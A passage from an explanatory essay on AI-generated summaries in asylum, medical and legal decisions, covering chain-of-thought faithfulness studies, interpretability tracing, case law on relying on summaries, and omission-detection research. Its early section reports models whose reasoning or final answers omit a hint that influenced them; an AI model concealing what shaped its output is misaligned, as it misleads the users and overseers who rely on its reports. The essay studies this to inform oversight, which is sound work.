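These results look much better than Anthropic's, but the two tests are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 was in both, and its rate rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young suggests that this is because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge counted more things as an acknowledgement. A second method of judging the same 10,276 responses gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7, so the rate, like the number of errors found in medical notes, depends partly on who does the judging.

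The hint was also mentioned more often in the reasoning than in the final answer. A simple keyword search found a mention in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A product that shows only the finished text may therefore hide the most useful evidence about how the model reached it.

None of these models was summarising a document, but a case file can contain something like the professor's hint, such as a note from an earlier official who thought the applicant was lying. If the note influenced the tone of a summary, the model's reasoning might not mention it.

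A test on actual summaries gave more encouraging results. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's explanation of one output helps people predict its later ones. GPT-4 Turbo summarised a news article and explained in general terms what the summary should include, such as the key event. It then summarised other articles that contained the same elements, and student annotators checked whether those elements appeared in the new summaries. On average, 81 per cent did when the model wrote its explanation before the summary, and 89 per cent did when it wrote it afterwards. For medical suggestions, the figures were only 51 and 59 per cent.

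This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that models' ratings of importance matched their summaries only weakly, because the tests measured different things. Almost any news summary includes the key event, so an explanation that mentions it will usually predict correctly without being very informative. Limpijankit and colleagues also checked only whether the elements listed in the explanation appeared in the summary. An explanation that listed "main events and dates" would get full marks for the asylum summary, because it didn't list doubts.

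The evidence supports using written reasoning only to find doubts that the model dropped. If the reasoning mentions one, the caseworker should look for it in the interview, but they learn very little if it mentions none. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who similarly argue that written reasoning can be informative for monitoring even when it doesn't exactly match the model's computation.

It can also take a long time to read. In Young's test, the typical length for a single multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words). A judge would do better to search such a text for words like "unsure" or "omit" than to read all of it, and could spend the time saved on the witness statement.

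### Tracing the model's internal steps

Researchers can also study the model's computation directly. The calculations inside a language model are hard to read because each unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model that imitates many of Haiku's calculations with 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city.

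The researchers then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the output. The strength of each connection is the activity of the first feature multiplied by its effect on the next. They removed weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers also tested the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

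Tracing therefore lets researchers change a supposed step and see whether the output changes, which written reasoning doesn't allow. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces the internal activity behind selected sentences of a model's written reasoning to detect reasoning that doesn't match that activity.

However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes captured a small fraction of what the model did. Understanding how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. Language models can now do some of this work, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate feature labelling. But someone still has to check the labels, which are also generated text.

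The replacement model also does not explain attention, which moves information from one part of the text to another. It copies the original model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed. This limitation is especially important for summaries. The main question about the asylum summary is why the model used statement 3 and not statement 5, and much of the answer may lie in those attention patterns.

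Some researchers have looked inside models as they summarise. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) compares a model's attention and internal activity before and after further training on summarisation, which shows where the model changed. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by He and colleagues, who found circuits in a medical model that detect patients' symptoms across different tasks. Neither result explains why a model left a particular fact out of a summary of a long file. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), much of the detailed research concerns small and medium-sized models and narrow tasks, and the methods remain difficult to apply reliably to the largest models.

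A doctor in a clinic can't use a graph of features. A judge might hear expert evidence about such a graph in a dispute over a faulty system, as courts already hear other technical evidence. The expert would need to explain how well the replacement model matched the original on the summarised document, and whether experiments on the original confirmed the graph.

### A true account of a misleading summary

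Even a complete account of the process would not show whether the summary is right. The process that misled the caseworker would produce an accurate summary for an applicant who was sure of every date. Someone has to compare the summary with the interview to tell the two cases apart.

Rudin gives an example of how an account can be accurate and still not help. An image classifier mapped the areas of a picture it had used as evidence for a Siberian husky, and those it had used as evidence for a flute. The two maps looked almost the same. Someone who saw only the husky map might have found it convincing, but it showed where the evidence came from, not whether the answer was right.

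Defenders of the view can reply that knowing the process is necessary for scrutiny but not sufficient. But a caseworker who reads all six statements will find the doubt whether or not they have seen the instruction. The reply is stronger for a file of 400 pages, where the reader has to choose which parts to read. Someone who knows that the software favours dated events can search the file for words such as "unsure" or "about". Knowing the process makes checking such a file much more efficient, but it doesn't replace the check.

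### What developers and auditors can do with it

People responsible for the software can use much of the information that the reader can't. A developer who finds that statement 5 had almost no influence can change the instruction, summarise the same interviews again and check whether the new summaries preserve doubts. Causal attribution and tracing can also suggest why a change failed, which an error rate alone doesn't show. Spending 32 times the cost of a summary is reasonable for a few hundred test documents, even if it is too much for every patient.

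An auditor of the system needs a record of the instructions, settings and model version behind each summary. With that record, they can check whether omissions increased after an update and which past cases might be affected. They can also run paired tests for bias, in which only one detail changes, such as the person's sex. For these tests, the auditor must know that everything else stayed the same, but no one needs to understand the model's internal steps.

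Disclosure can also help the people affected. If an applicant's lawyer learns that the software always prompts for main events with dates, they can argue that it is likely to omit doubts from summaries of other applicants' interviews. A lawyer who knows only that statement 5 is missing from one summary may have to treat the omission as an isolated mistake.

The caseworker could then use the result of this work without repeating it. A warning beside the summary that "this tool often leaves out doubts about dates" would be more useful to them than a graph of features or a list of weights. Someone would have to retest the warning whenever the supplier replaced the model or edited the instruction, because it might no longer be true.

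## The view that the professional must read the original

A warning that a tool often leaves out doubts about dates is useful because it prompts the caseworker to return to the interview. On another view, the caseworker should read the interview even without a warning. Citations, error rates and accounts of the process describe the summary, but the decision is about the applicant, whose own evidence is in the interview. People who hold this view accept that a summary can help someone find their way around a file, but they object when a decision depends on a document that the decision-maker has not read.

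### Why nothing else might do

The main reason is that nobody can know in advance which facts will matter. The software summarised the interview before anyone compared it with the court document. The doubt in statement 5 seemed minor then and became decisive only when a second date turned up. A caseworker who had read the interview would probably remember the doubt, or at least know where to look.

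The strict version of the view requires the professional to read the whole file. A moderate version requires them to read in full any document their reasons depend on. Under this version, a caseworker who planned to refuse the claim because of the date would have to read all six statements, not just the cited one, and would find the doubt. But they could still miss a doubt the applicant had expressed in a separate letter.

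### Deciding on evidence that others have sifted

Courts dealt with this problem long before language models existed, because senior officials have always relied on summaries by their staff.

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City Stock Yards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The law required a "full hearing" first. The agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court ruled that the agents were entitled to prove this and, if they did, to have the order set aside. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary himself had to consider and appraise the evidence that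 justified the order.

The Court distinguished this from delegation. The Secretary could have left the whole decision to the Assistant Secretary who had heard the oral argument. Instead, the Secretary made the decision himself, allegedly without having heard any of the argument.

The case returned to the US Supreme Court two years later, after the Secretary had testified. He had dipped into the roughly 10,000 pages of oral evidence and over 1,000 pages of statistics for the gist, read the agents' written arguments and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and discussed 180 draft findings with the officials who had prepared them. He then adopted the findings with a few changes to the rates. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, and said that judges should not probe an official's thinking if he had given a proper hearing.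 But it struck down the order because the officials who drafted the findings had in effect been prosecuting the agents, who had no chance to see the findings and answer them.

When the Government asked for a rehearing, the Court added that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings based on his own consideration of the evidence. It is therefore uncertain whether his limited reading would have been enough if the agents had been able to reply.

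The agents' lawyers also argued that where the evidence could support opposing conclusions, subordinates should present both sides in the summary and leave the choice to the person deciding. The Court did not adopt this as a rule, but it would be a sensible instruction for a summariser. The asylum summary does not follow it, because stating "on 14 March" makes the choice for the caseworker.

### What a summary must contain

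*Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986) is the leading Australian case. A minister had to decide whether to grant land to Aboriginal claimants. A mining company had told the government that the grant would affect its uranium deposit, but the department's summary left this out, and the High Court of Australia ruled against the minister.

The court accepted that no minister could read all the relevant papers and that a minister could reasonably rely on a summary by officials. Nobody can complain if the summary omits something insignificant. But a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact the law requires the minister to consider has failed to consider that fact and has not decided lawfully. One of the judges, Brennan, described the facts that matter as those "which give shape and substance to the matter". Another, Mason,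 thought that nearly every statute of this kind implies a duty to decide on the most current material available. On that reasoning, even a perfect summary could become inadequate when a new document arrived.

A bad summary can therefore make the decision unlawful. The minister's ignorance of the missing fact is no defence, because it is the reason the decision is unlawful. A minister who reads only the summary can't tell whether it is safe to rely on, so someone has to compare it with the file. If no official does this before the decision, the losing side's lawyers may do it afterwards.

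The Court of Appeal in England relied on this reasoning in 2005, after ministers had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety. Health shops complained that the ministers had not known that a leading expert, Professor Ernst, opposed the ban and had published an analysis of the research to support his position. The lower court had ruled that it was enough for civil servants to know. According to Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor v. Department of Health*, a digest of the judgment, the Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that what officials know does not count as the minister's knowledge unless they pass it on. The court added that ministers need not know every detail, but must know enough to take everything legally relevant into account.

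The health shops still lost, because officials had told the minister who signed the order on medicines that Ernst disagreed, and had summarised his objections. So a summary can be brief as long as it reports any serious objection and the grounds for it. In the asylum case, adding "the applicant was unsure of the date of arrest" would have lengthened the summary by only nine words.

The ruling also answers an argument a supplier might make, that the software took the whole interview into account. Statement 5 was in the model's input, but that did not inform the caseworker of it.

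### When the summary alone is enough

In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered a decision by a minister who had read only documents written by his department. McQueen, an American living in Australia, lost his visa in 2019 because he failed a statutory character test. He asked the minister to restore it. His representations and the other material came to 213 pages, including letters from his partner and children and a parole board's finding that he would not present an unacceptable risk to the community. The department gave the minister all of this, along with a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing. The minister read only the summary and the draft reasons, which he adopted as his own.

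Two lower courts ruled that he should have read the representations himself. The second gave examples of what the summary had lost. Asked about the risk of reoffending, McQueen had written that he would be risking his own life and his children's. The court thought that seeing this answer in his handwriting might leave quite a different impression.

The High Court did not doubt that, but it allowed the minister's appeal. A decision-maker must "read, identify, understand and evaluate" the representations, but the statute does not prescribe the form in which they must reach the minister. He could therefore rely on the summary if it was adequate and accurate. McQueen's claim failed. The court also noted that the summary gave references to the file, so the minister could have looked further.

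The judgment shows a weakness in the strict version of the view. The lower court had accepted that the minister need not read every word on every page, but nobody had made clear how much direct reading would be enough. The moderate version is definite about this, though McQueen's minister would have failed to meet its requirement too.

However, *McQueen* sets a legal minimum. The High Court held only that the law did not require the minister to read the originals, and it accepted that reading them might have changed the minister's impression. A professional who wants to decide well, and not just lawfully, has reason to do more than the law requires.

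The American and Australian results probably differ because the decisions were of different kinds. The stockyard law required a full hearing on evidence, which the US Supreme Court compared to a trial. The minister in McQueen had broad discretion to decide whether there was a good reason to restore the visa. An asylum decision shares features with both, since the caseworker has to find facts about one person but does not hold a hearing between two sides.

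### When no person has read the file

In all of these cases the summary or the findings came from officials, who at least had the chance to read the originals. The High Court relied on this in *McQueen*, explaining that a minister works with the help of a department, whose collective knowledge and experience the law treats as the minister's own. That sounds more generous than the English ruling on kava-kava, although both courts expected officials to tell the minister what was important.

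AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making*, a commentary on *McQueen*, explains that ministers have to trust their officials because they have far too many functions to read everything relevant to each decision. By contrast, reading the interview is a large part of a caseworker's job, and the caseworker may be the only official who would ever read it. If they rely on a generated summary, it is possible that nobody deciding the claim has read what the applicant said.

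A court might still accept an AI summary if it proved complete and accurate, since the rule in *Peko-Wallsend* depends on what a summary contains, not on who wrote it. But the court would have less reason to presume that the summary was accurate. These rulings apply to public officials exercising statutory powers. The duties of a doctor or a private auditor have other sources, though the reasoning about material omissions applies equally to their work.

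### The legal opinion on the Home Office's tools

In March 2026 three lawyers, Allen, Masters and Jackson, applied English law to AI summaries in a legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. They examined two tools that the Home Office provides for asylum caseworkers. One summarises interviews and the other answers questions using official notes on applicants' home countries. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group, commissioned the opinion to help others challenge the government's use of AI. The opinion is therefore legal advice to one side and not a ruling, and the lawyers had only public information about the tools.

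The lawyers first point out that both tools create new text. A tool that indexed the transcript could instead direct the caseworker to every paragraph that mentions torture, for example, to read the applicant's own words. A summary can filter those words out, and the lawyers struggle to see what it adds for a caseworker who must identify every material fact anyway. In the constructed case, an index entry reading "arrest: statements 3, 4 and 5" would have led directly to the statements that raise the doubt.

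The lawyers' main legal argument is that the human decision-maker must take the evidence into account, and that it is not enough for an AI tool to have done so. English law requires asylum decision-makers to consider everything material and to give each item the weight it deserves. Courts also expect the reasons to show that the decision-maker has properly considered every factor that might help the applicant.

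The lawyers see no problem if a caseworker uses the summary as an aid and also properly considers the whole source. If the caseworker relies on the summary instead and it omits something relevant, the decision may be unlawful because it ignores evidence. If the summary contains a mistake, the decision may also rest on a material error of fact. This is close to the reasoning in *Peko-Wallsend*, but the lawyers would go further than the High Court of Australia and tell caseworkers clearly that they must consider all of the original material.

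The department has a duty of its own. Under English law, a public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it makes a decision, which lawyers call the *Tameside* duty after an earlier case. The opinion argues that this duty is especially demanding here because a mistake could return someone to persecution. Before adopting the tools, the Home Office would have to:

- measure how often their outputs are inaccurate;
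- assess whether they make asylum decisions worse;
- assess the risk of bias and discrimination;
- consider whether something other than AI could save as much time.

It would then have to keep monitoring them. The Home Office has published a 9 per cent inaccuracy rate from its pilot of the interview tool, but the lawyers could not find out what it had counted as inaccurate.

Individual caseworkers wouldn't have to carry out these tests. The opinion combines two of the rival views, since it requires the department to know the tool's error rate and the caseworker to read the source.

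The lawyers also argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that AI is involved and to see the summary. Similarly, the stockyard agents won in 1938 because they could not answer findings they had never seen. An applicant shown the constructed summary might well notice that it had turned an uncertain date into a firm one.

The Home Office said in reply to a freedom of information request that decision-makers using its tool must still review the full transcript. If they always do, the opinion's main objection largely disappears. The lawyers are sceptical, because a decision-maker who has to check the whole transcript would save little or no time.

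### How judges use AI summaries

Judges in England and Wales already work under a rule like the one the lawyers want. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells them to read the underlying documents and holds them personally responsible for anything produced in their name.

In *VP Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 First-tier Tribunal decision in a tax dispute, the judge said they had used AI to summarise the documents. The judge had checked that the summaries were accurate and treated them only as a first draft. The decision was about the disclosure of documents, and the judge made it from the parties' written submissions without having to assess any witness's honesty.

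Few judicial tasks are better suited to an AI summary than this one. Each side had set out its position in writing, so it could compare the ruling with what it had argued, and the judge's disclosure gave it a reason to do so. The Open Rights Group's lawyers accept a similar use, in which a busy judge managing a case has AI summarise a long correspondence of mostly marginal importance. They add that there would usually be a hearing where the parties could correct a misunderstanding. An asylum interview is much less suitable, because the decision often depends on whether the caseworker believes the applicant, and the applicant may never see the summary.

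### When there is too much to read

The most obvious reply to this view is that professionals don't have time to read everything. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 asylum cases in the UK, covering 80,841 people, were awaiting a first decision. Doctors have a similar problem. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, timed general practitioners as they read simulated patient records, each containing ten past consultations. The median reading time was 7 minutes and 8 seconds, more than 70 per cent of a standard ten-minute appointment. At that rate, a doctor with 25 appointments a day would spend almost three hours reading. GPT-4 typically produced a summary in 16 seconds.

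The view requires professionals to read the original only when a decision depends on it. A doctor preparing for a routine appointment can use a summary to decide what to ask, and the patient can correct it. But the doctor would need to read the record before stopping a medicine because of something in the summary.

Departments can save time in other ways. The lawyers suggest hiring or training more caseworkers, making official notes easier to read, and using AI only to pick out claims that should clearly succeed. They also point out that bad decisions are expensive, citing a report in *The Times* that each asylum appeal costs around £4,000. Suppose reading the full transcript takes an extra hour and an hour of caseworker time costs £40. Skipping it would save money only if it led to fewer than one additional appeal in every hundred cases.

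None of this helps a doctor who has five minutes and a 400-page record. A rule that people have no time to follow can also produce false records. The minister in McQueen's case signed reasons stating that he had considered the documents McQueen submitted, but the courts found that he had not. The stockyard order likewise included a claim of "careful consideration of the entire record", but the US Supreme Court refused to treat that as proof. The lawyers recommend an audit trail to show whether caseworkers have looked at the source. It could show that someone had opened a transcript, but not how carefully they had read it.

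### When people write the summaries

Another reply is that human summaries contain mistakes too. If a minister may rely on an official's summary, it seems inconsistent to forbid a caseworker from relying on software that summarises equally well.

Shemtob and colleagues compared summaries written by doctors with summaries written by GPT-4. Seven general practitioners wrote 70 simulated records. A different doctor summarised each record in about 100 words, and GPT-4 also summarised it, following the same instruction. Three doctors rated each pair of summaries without being told who had written them.

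The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, but GPT-4's scored higher for 25 of the 70 records. The raters found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors', or about one for every six summaries. They also judged GPT-4 less likely to omit important information. Its main fault was including superfluous information. Raters agreed that a summary had none in 92 per cent of their ratings of the doctors' work, but in only 40 per cent of their ratings of GPT-4's.

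One of GPT-4's mistakes shows why a low error count may not be reassuring. According to its summary, a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the disease was becoming less well controlled. In fact, the doctor had increased the dose because the patient was tolerating it, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A reader of the summary would have believed that the patient was getting worse.

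The comparison has several limits. About 90 per cent of the time, the raters correctly guessed whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written the summary, so the ratings were hardly blind. The same seven doctors wrote the records and the human summaries, did the ratings and co-authored the study. They do not normally write such summaries at work, and GPT-4 is no longer current.

People outscored AI by a wider margin in a test on medical literature. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) had ten specialists each write a 200-to-300-word answer to a clinical question. Three language models answered the same questions using research abstracts that the software had retrieved. Each specialist then scored the answers to five questions, excluding the one they had written about. The table gives the average scores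 out of 10.

| Written by | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

The specialists preferred the human answer in 26 of 50 comparisons and correctly identified it in only 32. They valued good references, details such as doses, and clinical judgement. None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet, the best model, was statistically significant. But with only 50 evaluations, that doesn't show that the two were equally good, and the gap in usefulness was close to significant. The models were at a disadvantage if the specialists drew on full articles or their own experience.

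An expert reading a summary of published research can notice that an answer about migraine conflicts with what they already know, but a caseworker reading a summary of an applicant's file has no independent knowledge of when the police arrested the applicant.

The two studies undermine any claim that a summary is safe because a person wrote it. People who hold the view can accept this, because they would tell the professional to read the original in either case. They can also point to a difference in scale. If a single tool dropped an expression of doubt in one interview out of twenty, that would affect about 3,100 of the 62,171 cases waiting in September 2025. Human summarisers might make as many mistakes in total, but their habits would vary, and a colleague could ask any of them what they had left out. But once someone finds a fault in a shared tool, the supplier can try to correct it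 for every case at once.

Neither study required anyone to make a decision, so they can't show whether people decide better after reading the original than after reading a good summary. Reading the original isn't perfectly reliable either. A tired caseworker near the end of a long transcript could miss the sentence "I am not sure of the date of my arrest".

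## Whether a reader can find what a summary leaves out

A tired caseworker might miss a sentence when reading an interview, but one who reads only the summary cannot see a sentence it leaves out. The four views differ first on whether a professional can discover an omission without reading the whole source.

A fabricated claim appears in the summary, so the reader can follow its citation and find that the source doesn't support it. The summary doesn't mention the doubt in statement 5, so the reader has no citation to check for it.

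Looking for omissions also takes far more work than looking for fabrications, because the reader has to start from the source. If a 400-page file has 25 sentences a page, a reader can check a 40-statement summary of it for fabrications by checking 40 statements, but has to check 10,000 sentences for omissions, which amounts to reading the file.

Occasionally a summary contains a clue that something is missing. A doctor who sees insulin on a list of medicines but no mention of diabetes will suspect an omission, because they know what such a record normally contains. Nothing looks missing from the asylum summary, since most people can date their own arrest. The caseworker did get a clue from the court document, but took it as evidence against the applicant.

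### What physicians noticed in chart summaries

In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried a tool in the patient record that used GPT-4 to summarise notes they chose. According to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the physicians commented on 147 summaries. Of these comments, 71 included praise, 46 reported missing information and only 5 reported a hallucination or other error. One summary left out that a patient was a candidate for a kidney transplant and was already having tests for it, although this was in one of the notes it summarised.

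In one of the five errors, the summary misstated the severity of a narrowed heart valve. According to the paper's discussion, the summary replaced "moderate" with "severe", but according to the physician's comment, the cardiology note had "severe" and the summary had "moderate". If the comment is right, the summary made a serious condition look less urgent. Either way, a link to the cardiology note would have exposed the change, but no link would have led to the transplant tests, which the summary left out.

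The counts don't show how often each error occurred, because nobody compared every summary with its notes. The physicians reported what they happened to notice, so there were probably further omissions. The tool was also old and could handle only 8,192 tokens, which sometimes limited it to two notes. Current models can read far more, but a higher limit would not have prevented the omission of the transplant tests, which were in the text the tool read.

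The supplier also required a positive or negative rating for each summary. Some summaries that physicians rated positive also received critical free-text comments, so a hospital that monitored only the ratings would have missed some of these problems.

### Automated checkers and missing facts

Suppliers often use another language model to check each summary against its source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such checkers can find omissions. The same team carried out the census of three AI scribes, and their company deploys a checker of this kind.

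The researchers began with transcripts of consultations. For each transcript, models listed the facts and revised a clinical note until it contained all the important ones. The researchers then made copies of these notes with one planted error each, removing a fact from 293 copies and adding or altering one in the other 202.

Eight versions of a checker, all using GPT-5.4, scored the flawed copies and the intact notes. When the error was an added or altered fact, they scored the flawed copy lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, the range was only 50 to 63 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

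A hospital has no intact copy of a note to compare with. On single notes, the version that had ranked omissions best flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the intact ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two other versions flagged more than 40 per cent of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged about 32 per cent of the intact ones.

Fox and colleagues tried five ways to make the checker detect omissions. They told it to look for missing information, asked for a score instead of a yes or no, asked eight times and combined the answers, reworded the instructions, and used software to search for better instructions. None of these produced a usable detector. Their company's own checker had an instruction saying that omissions "are NOT errors", and deleting that instruction did not help. Adding a request to report significant omissions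 raised the share of omissions it caught from 13.1 to 25.6 per cent, but the checker still flagged 12.1 per cent of intact notes.

Omissions are probably harder for a model to find than unsupported statements for the same reason that citations don't reveal them. A missing fact leaves no words in the summary to compare with the transcript. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models were given both an original text and an edited copy. The models were good at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9 per cent when they had to find deletions.

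People may not have this imbalance. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions and about the same share of planted factual errors. They had no source document to compare the drafts with, so the result shows how poor unaided review can be at catching both, but not how much a citation would have helped.

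### Turning an omission into a question

Detection improved when the researchers gave the checker something specific to look for. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The checker decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
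4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the asylum interview, the list might include "the applicant is unsure of the date of arrest". The checker would then only have to decide whether the summary contains that fact, which it plainly does not.

In a cheaper method, one model lists the facts and checks them in a single step. The instruction for it came from the search for better wording, but it worked only when the researchers let the model reason at length before answering.

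| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | Cost per note | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary checkers | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.036 | A score |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its importance |
| List and check in one step | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

Detection rates were higher for omissions graded critical, at 39.7 per cent for the separate checks and 58.9 per cent for the single step. The separate checks cost more but may still be more useful to a doctor, who can confirm "the allergy to clindamycin is missing" in seconds but would have to reread the note against the transcript to investigate a low score.

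Both methods miss most omissions. They do worst when the main statement of a fact is missing but the note still mentions it elsewhere, usually under another heading. The separate checks caught none of these 57 cases and the single step caught four. A doctor who read the whole note might still find the fact, but one who turned straight to the examination findings would not.

An omission can also be hard to detect from a completeness score. When the researchers averaged the answers for all the facts, intact notes scored 95.3 per cent and notes with an omission scored 92.9 per cent, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. A supplier's claim that its summaries are "93 per cent complete" could therefore be true even if every summary left out a critical fact.

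The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their census. Real notes leave out more than the repaired ones did, so false alarms rose to 22.4 per cent for the separate checks and 44.2 per cent for the single step. After they reset the single step's threshold on these notes, it flagged 32.2 per cent of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2 per cent of the others. A hospital would have to tune such a checker on its own notes.

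A different model from Google's Gemini family detected omissions better on single notes, but it was still much better at finding added or altered facts than missing ones. Newer models may narrow this gap, but they would still have to classify which facts are critical. A model that graded the interview without the court document could reasonably have marked the doubt as supporting rather than critical, and the software would then have raised no flag. Flagging missing supporting facts as well would have caught 59.0 per cent of omissions, but it would also have flagged 35.7 per cent of intact notes.

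### How CARE sets its thresholds

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that flags sentences in a medical summary that the source may not support. It also highlights sentences in the source that seem important but missing from the summary. These highlights give the reader a place to start looking for omissions.

Any such tool needs a threshold for how suspicious a sentence must be before the tool marks it. CARE sets its thresholds by conformal calibration, which tests candidate thresholds on past documents with known errors and picks one that should keep missed errors below a chosen limit in future documents. The researchers mostly used a limit of 15 per cent.

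Unsupported sentences are the simpler case. The numbers in this example are invented:

1. The developers take 39 past summaries and label every sentence as supported or unsupported.
2. A cheaper model judges each sentence five times. The average gives a support score between 0 and 1.
3. The software tries a threshold and flags every sentence that scores at or below it. A summary counts as a failure if any unsupported sentence escapes.
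4. The software picks the lowest threshold that keeps (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) at or below 0.15, where *k* is the number of failures and *n* is the number of summaries.

Suppose a threshold of 0.4 leaves nine failures, 0.5 leaves seven and 0.6 leaves five. Adding 1 to each count and dividing by 40 gives 25, 20 and 15 per cent, so the software picks 0.6. The added 1 counts the next, unseen summary as a failure, which allows for the small sample. If new summaries resemble the old ones, the chance that one contains an unsupported sentence that the software didn't flag is at most 15 per cent at this threshold.

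Finding omissions requires two scores for each source sentence, one for its importance and one for how likely it is to be absent from the summary. Suppose statement 5 in the source is judged five times, once as "essential" (1 point), three times as "relevant" (half a point each) and once as "not relevant" (0). Its importance score is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. If it is judged missing from the summary all five times, its absence score is 1.

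CARE highlights a sentence only if its importance and absence scores both reach their thresholds, so it has to test the thresholds in pairs. When the researchers calibrated the importance threshold alone and then added an untested absence threshold, the software missed 19 to 50 per cent of omissions on average.

For each pair, the software calculates the share of each document's omissions that would stay hidden and averages these shares across the documents. It then calculates how likely an average this low would be if the true average were above 15 per cent. It accepts the pair if this probability, the *p*-value, is at most 0.05. It tests the loosest pair first and stops at the first pair that fails. Of the accepted pairs, it uses the one that highlights the fewest sentences. The table shows an invented calibration on 100 documents of 100 sentences each.

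| Importance threshold | Absence threshold | Omissions hidden | *p*-value | Accepted | Sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | Below 0.0001 | Yes | 100 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.0003 | Yes | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5% | 0.004 | Yes | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.075 | No | 25 |

The last pair hid only 8 per cent of omissions, but this could too easily be luck. If the true rate were 15 per cent, the chance of eight or fewer failures in 100 attempts would be 0.0275. The test multiplies this by *e* (about 2.72) to allow for partial failures, which gives 0.075. The software therefore uses the third pair and highlights 45 sentences.

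Statement 5 only just qualifies under that pair. If one "relevant" had been "not relevant", its importance score would have been 0.4 and the software would have left it unmarked.

The guarantee requires a sample of at least 19 documents. Even if no omission stays hidden, the *p*-value for *n* documents is 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 19. With a smaller sample, CARE highlights the entire source.

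### What the guarantee does not cover

CARE kept average missed errors within the limit on all five document collections that Bedi and colleagues tried. In one recorded consultation, it highlighted 6 of the 38 turns, including both of the summary's omissions. One was the doctor's remark that the patient had no vision problems after cataract surgery.

But the limit for omissions applies to an average over many documents. In the three collections of long documents, between 56 and 94 per cent of documents had at least one omission that CARE did not highlight. A caseworker who needed to see every doubt about a date could not rely on CARE. The average could also hide poor results for a particular group, such as applicants who spoke through an interpreter. There is up to a 5 per cent chance that the calibration documents were misleading and the true average is above the limit.

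The guarantee no longer holds if the type of document changes. For example, a hospital that moved from short visit notes to discharge records would have to calibrate again.

It also depends on the labels. GPT-5 labelled which sentences were important, using one human-written summary of each document as a guide. The researchers then applied the thresholds to a few visit notes that two clinicians had labelled. On average, 6.7 per cent of omissions stayed hidden by one clinician's labels. By the other's, the figure was 21.0 per cent, which is over the limit. A hospital could calibrate on its own doctors' labels, but they would still reflect what belongs in a good general summary, not what a particular decision will depend on.

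Keeping within the limit can also require a lot of reading. CARE highlighted 26 to 29 per cent of the source in the two collections of short documents, but 62 to 72 per cent in the collections of long ones. In hospital discharge records, it highlighted about 236 of 358 sentences. People most want summaries of long records, but a doctor with that much to review might as well read the whole record.

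### Three clinicians with and without the flags

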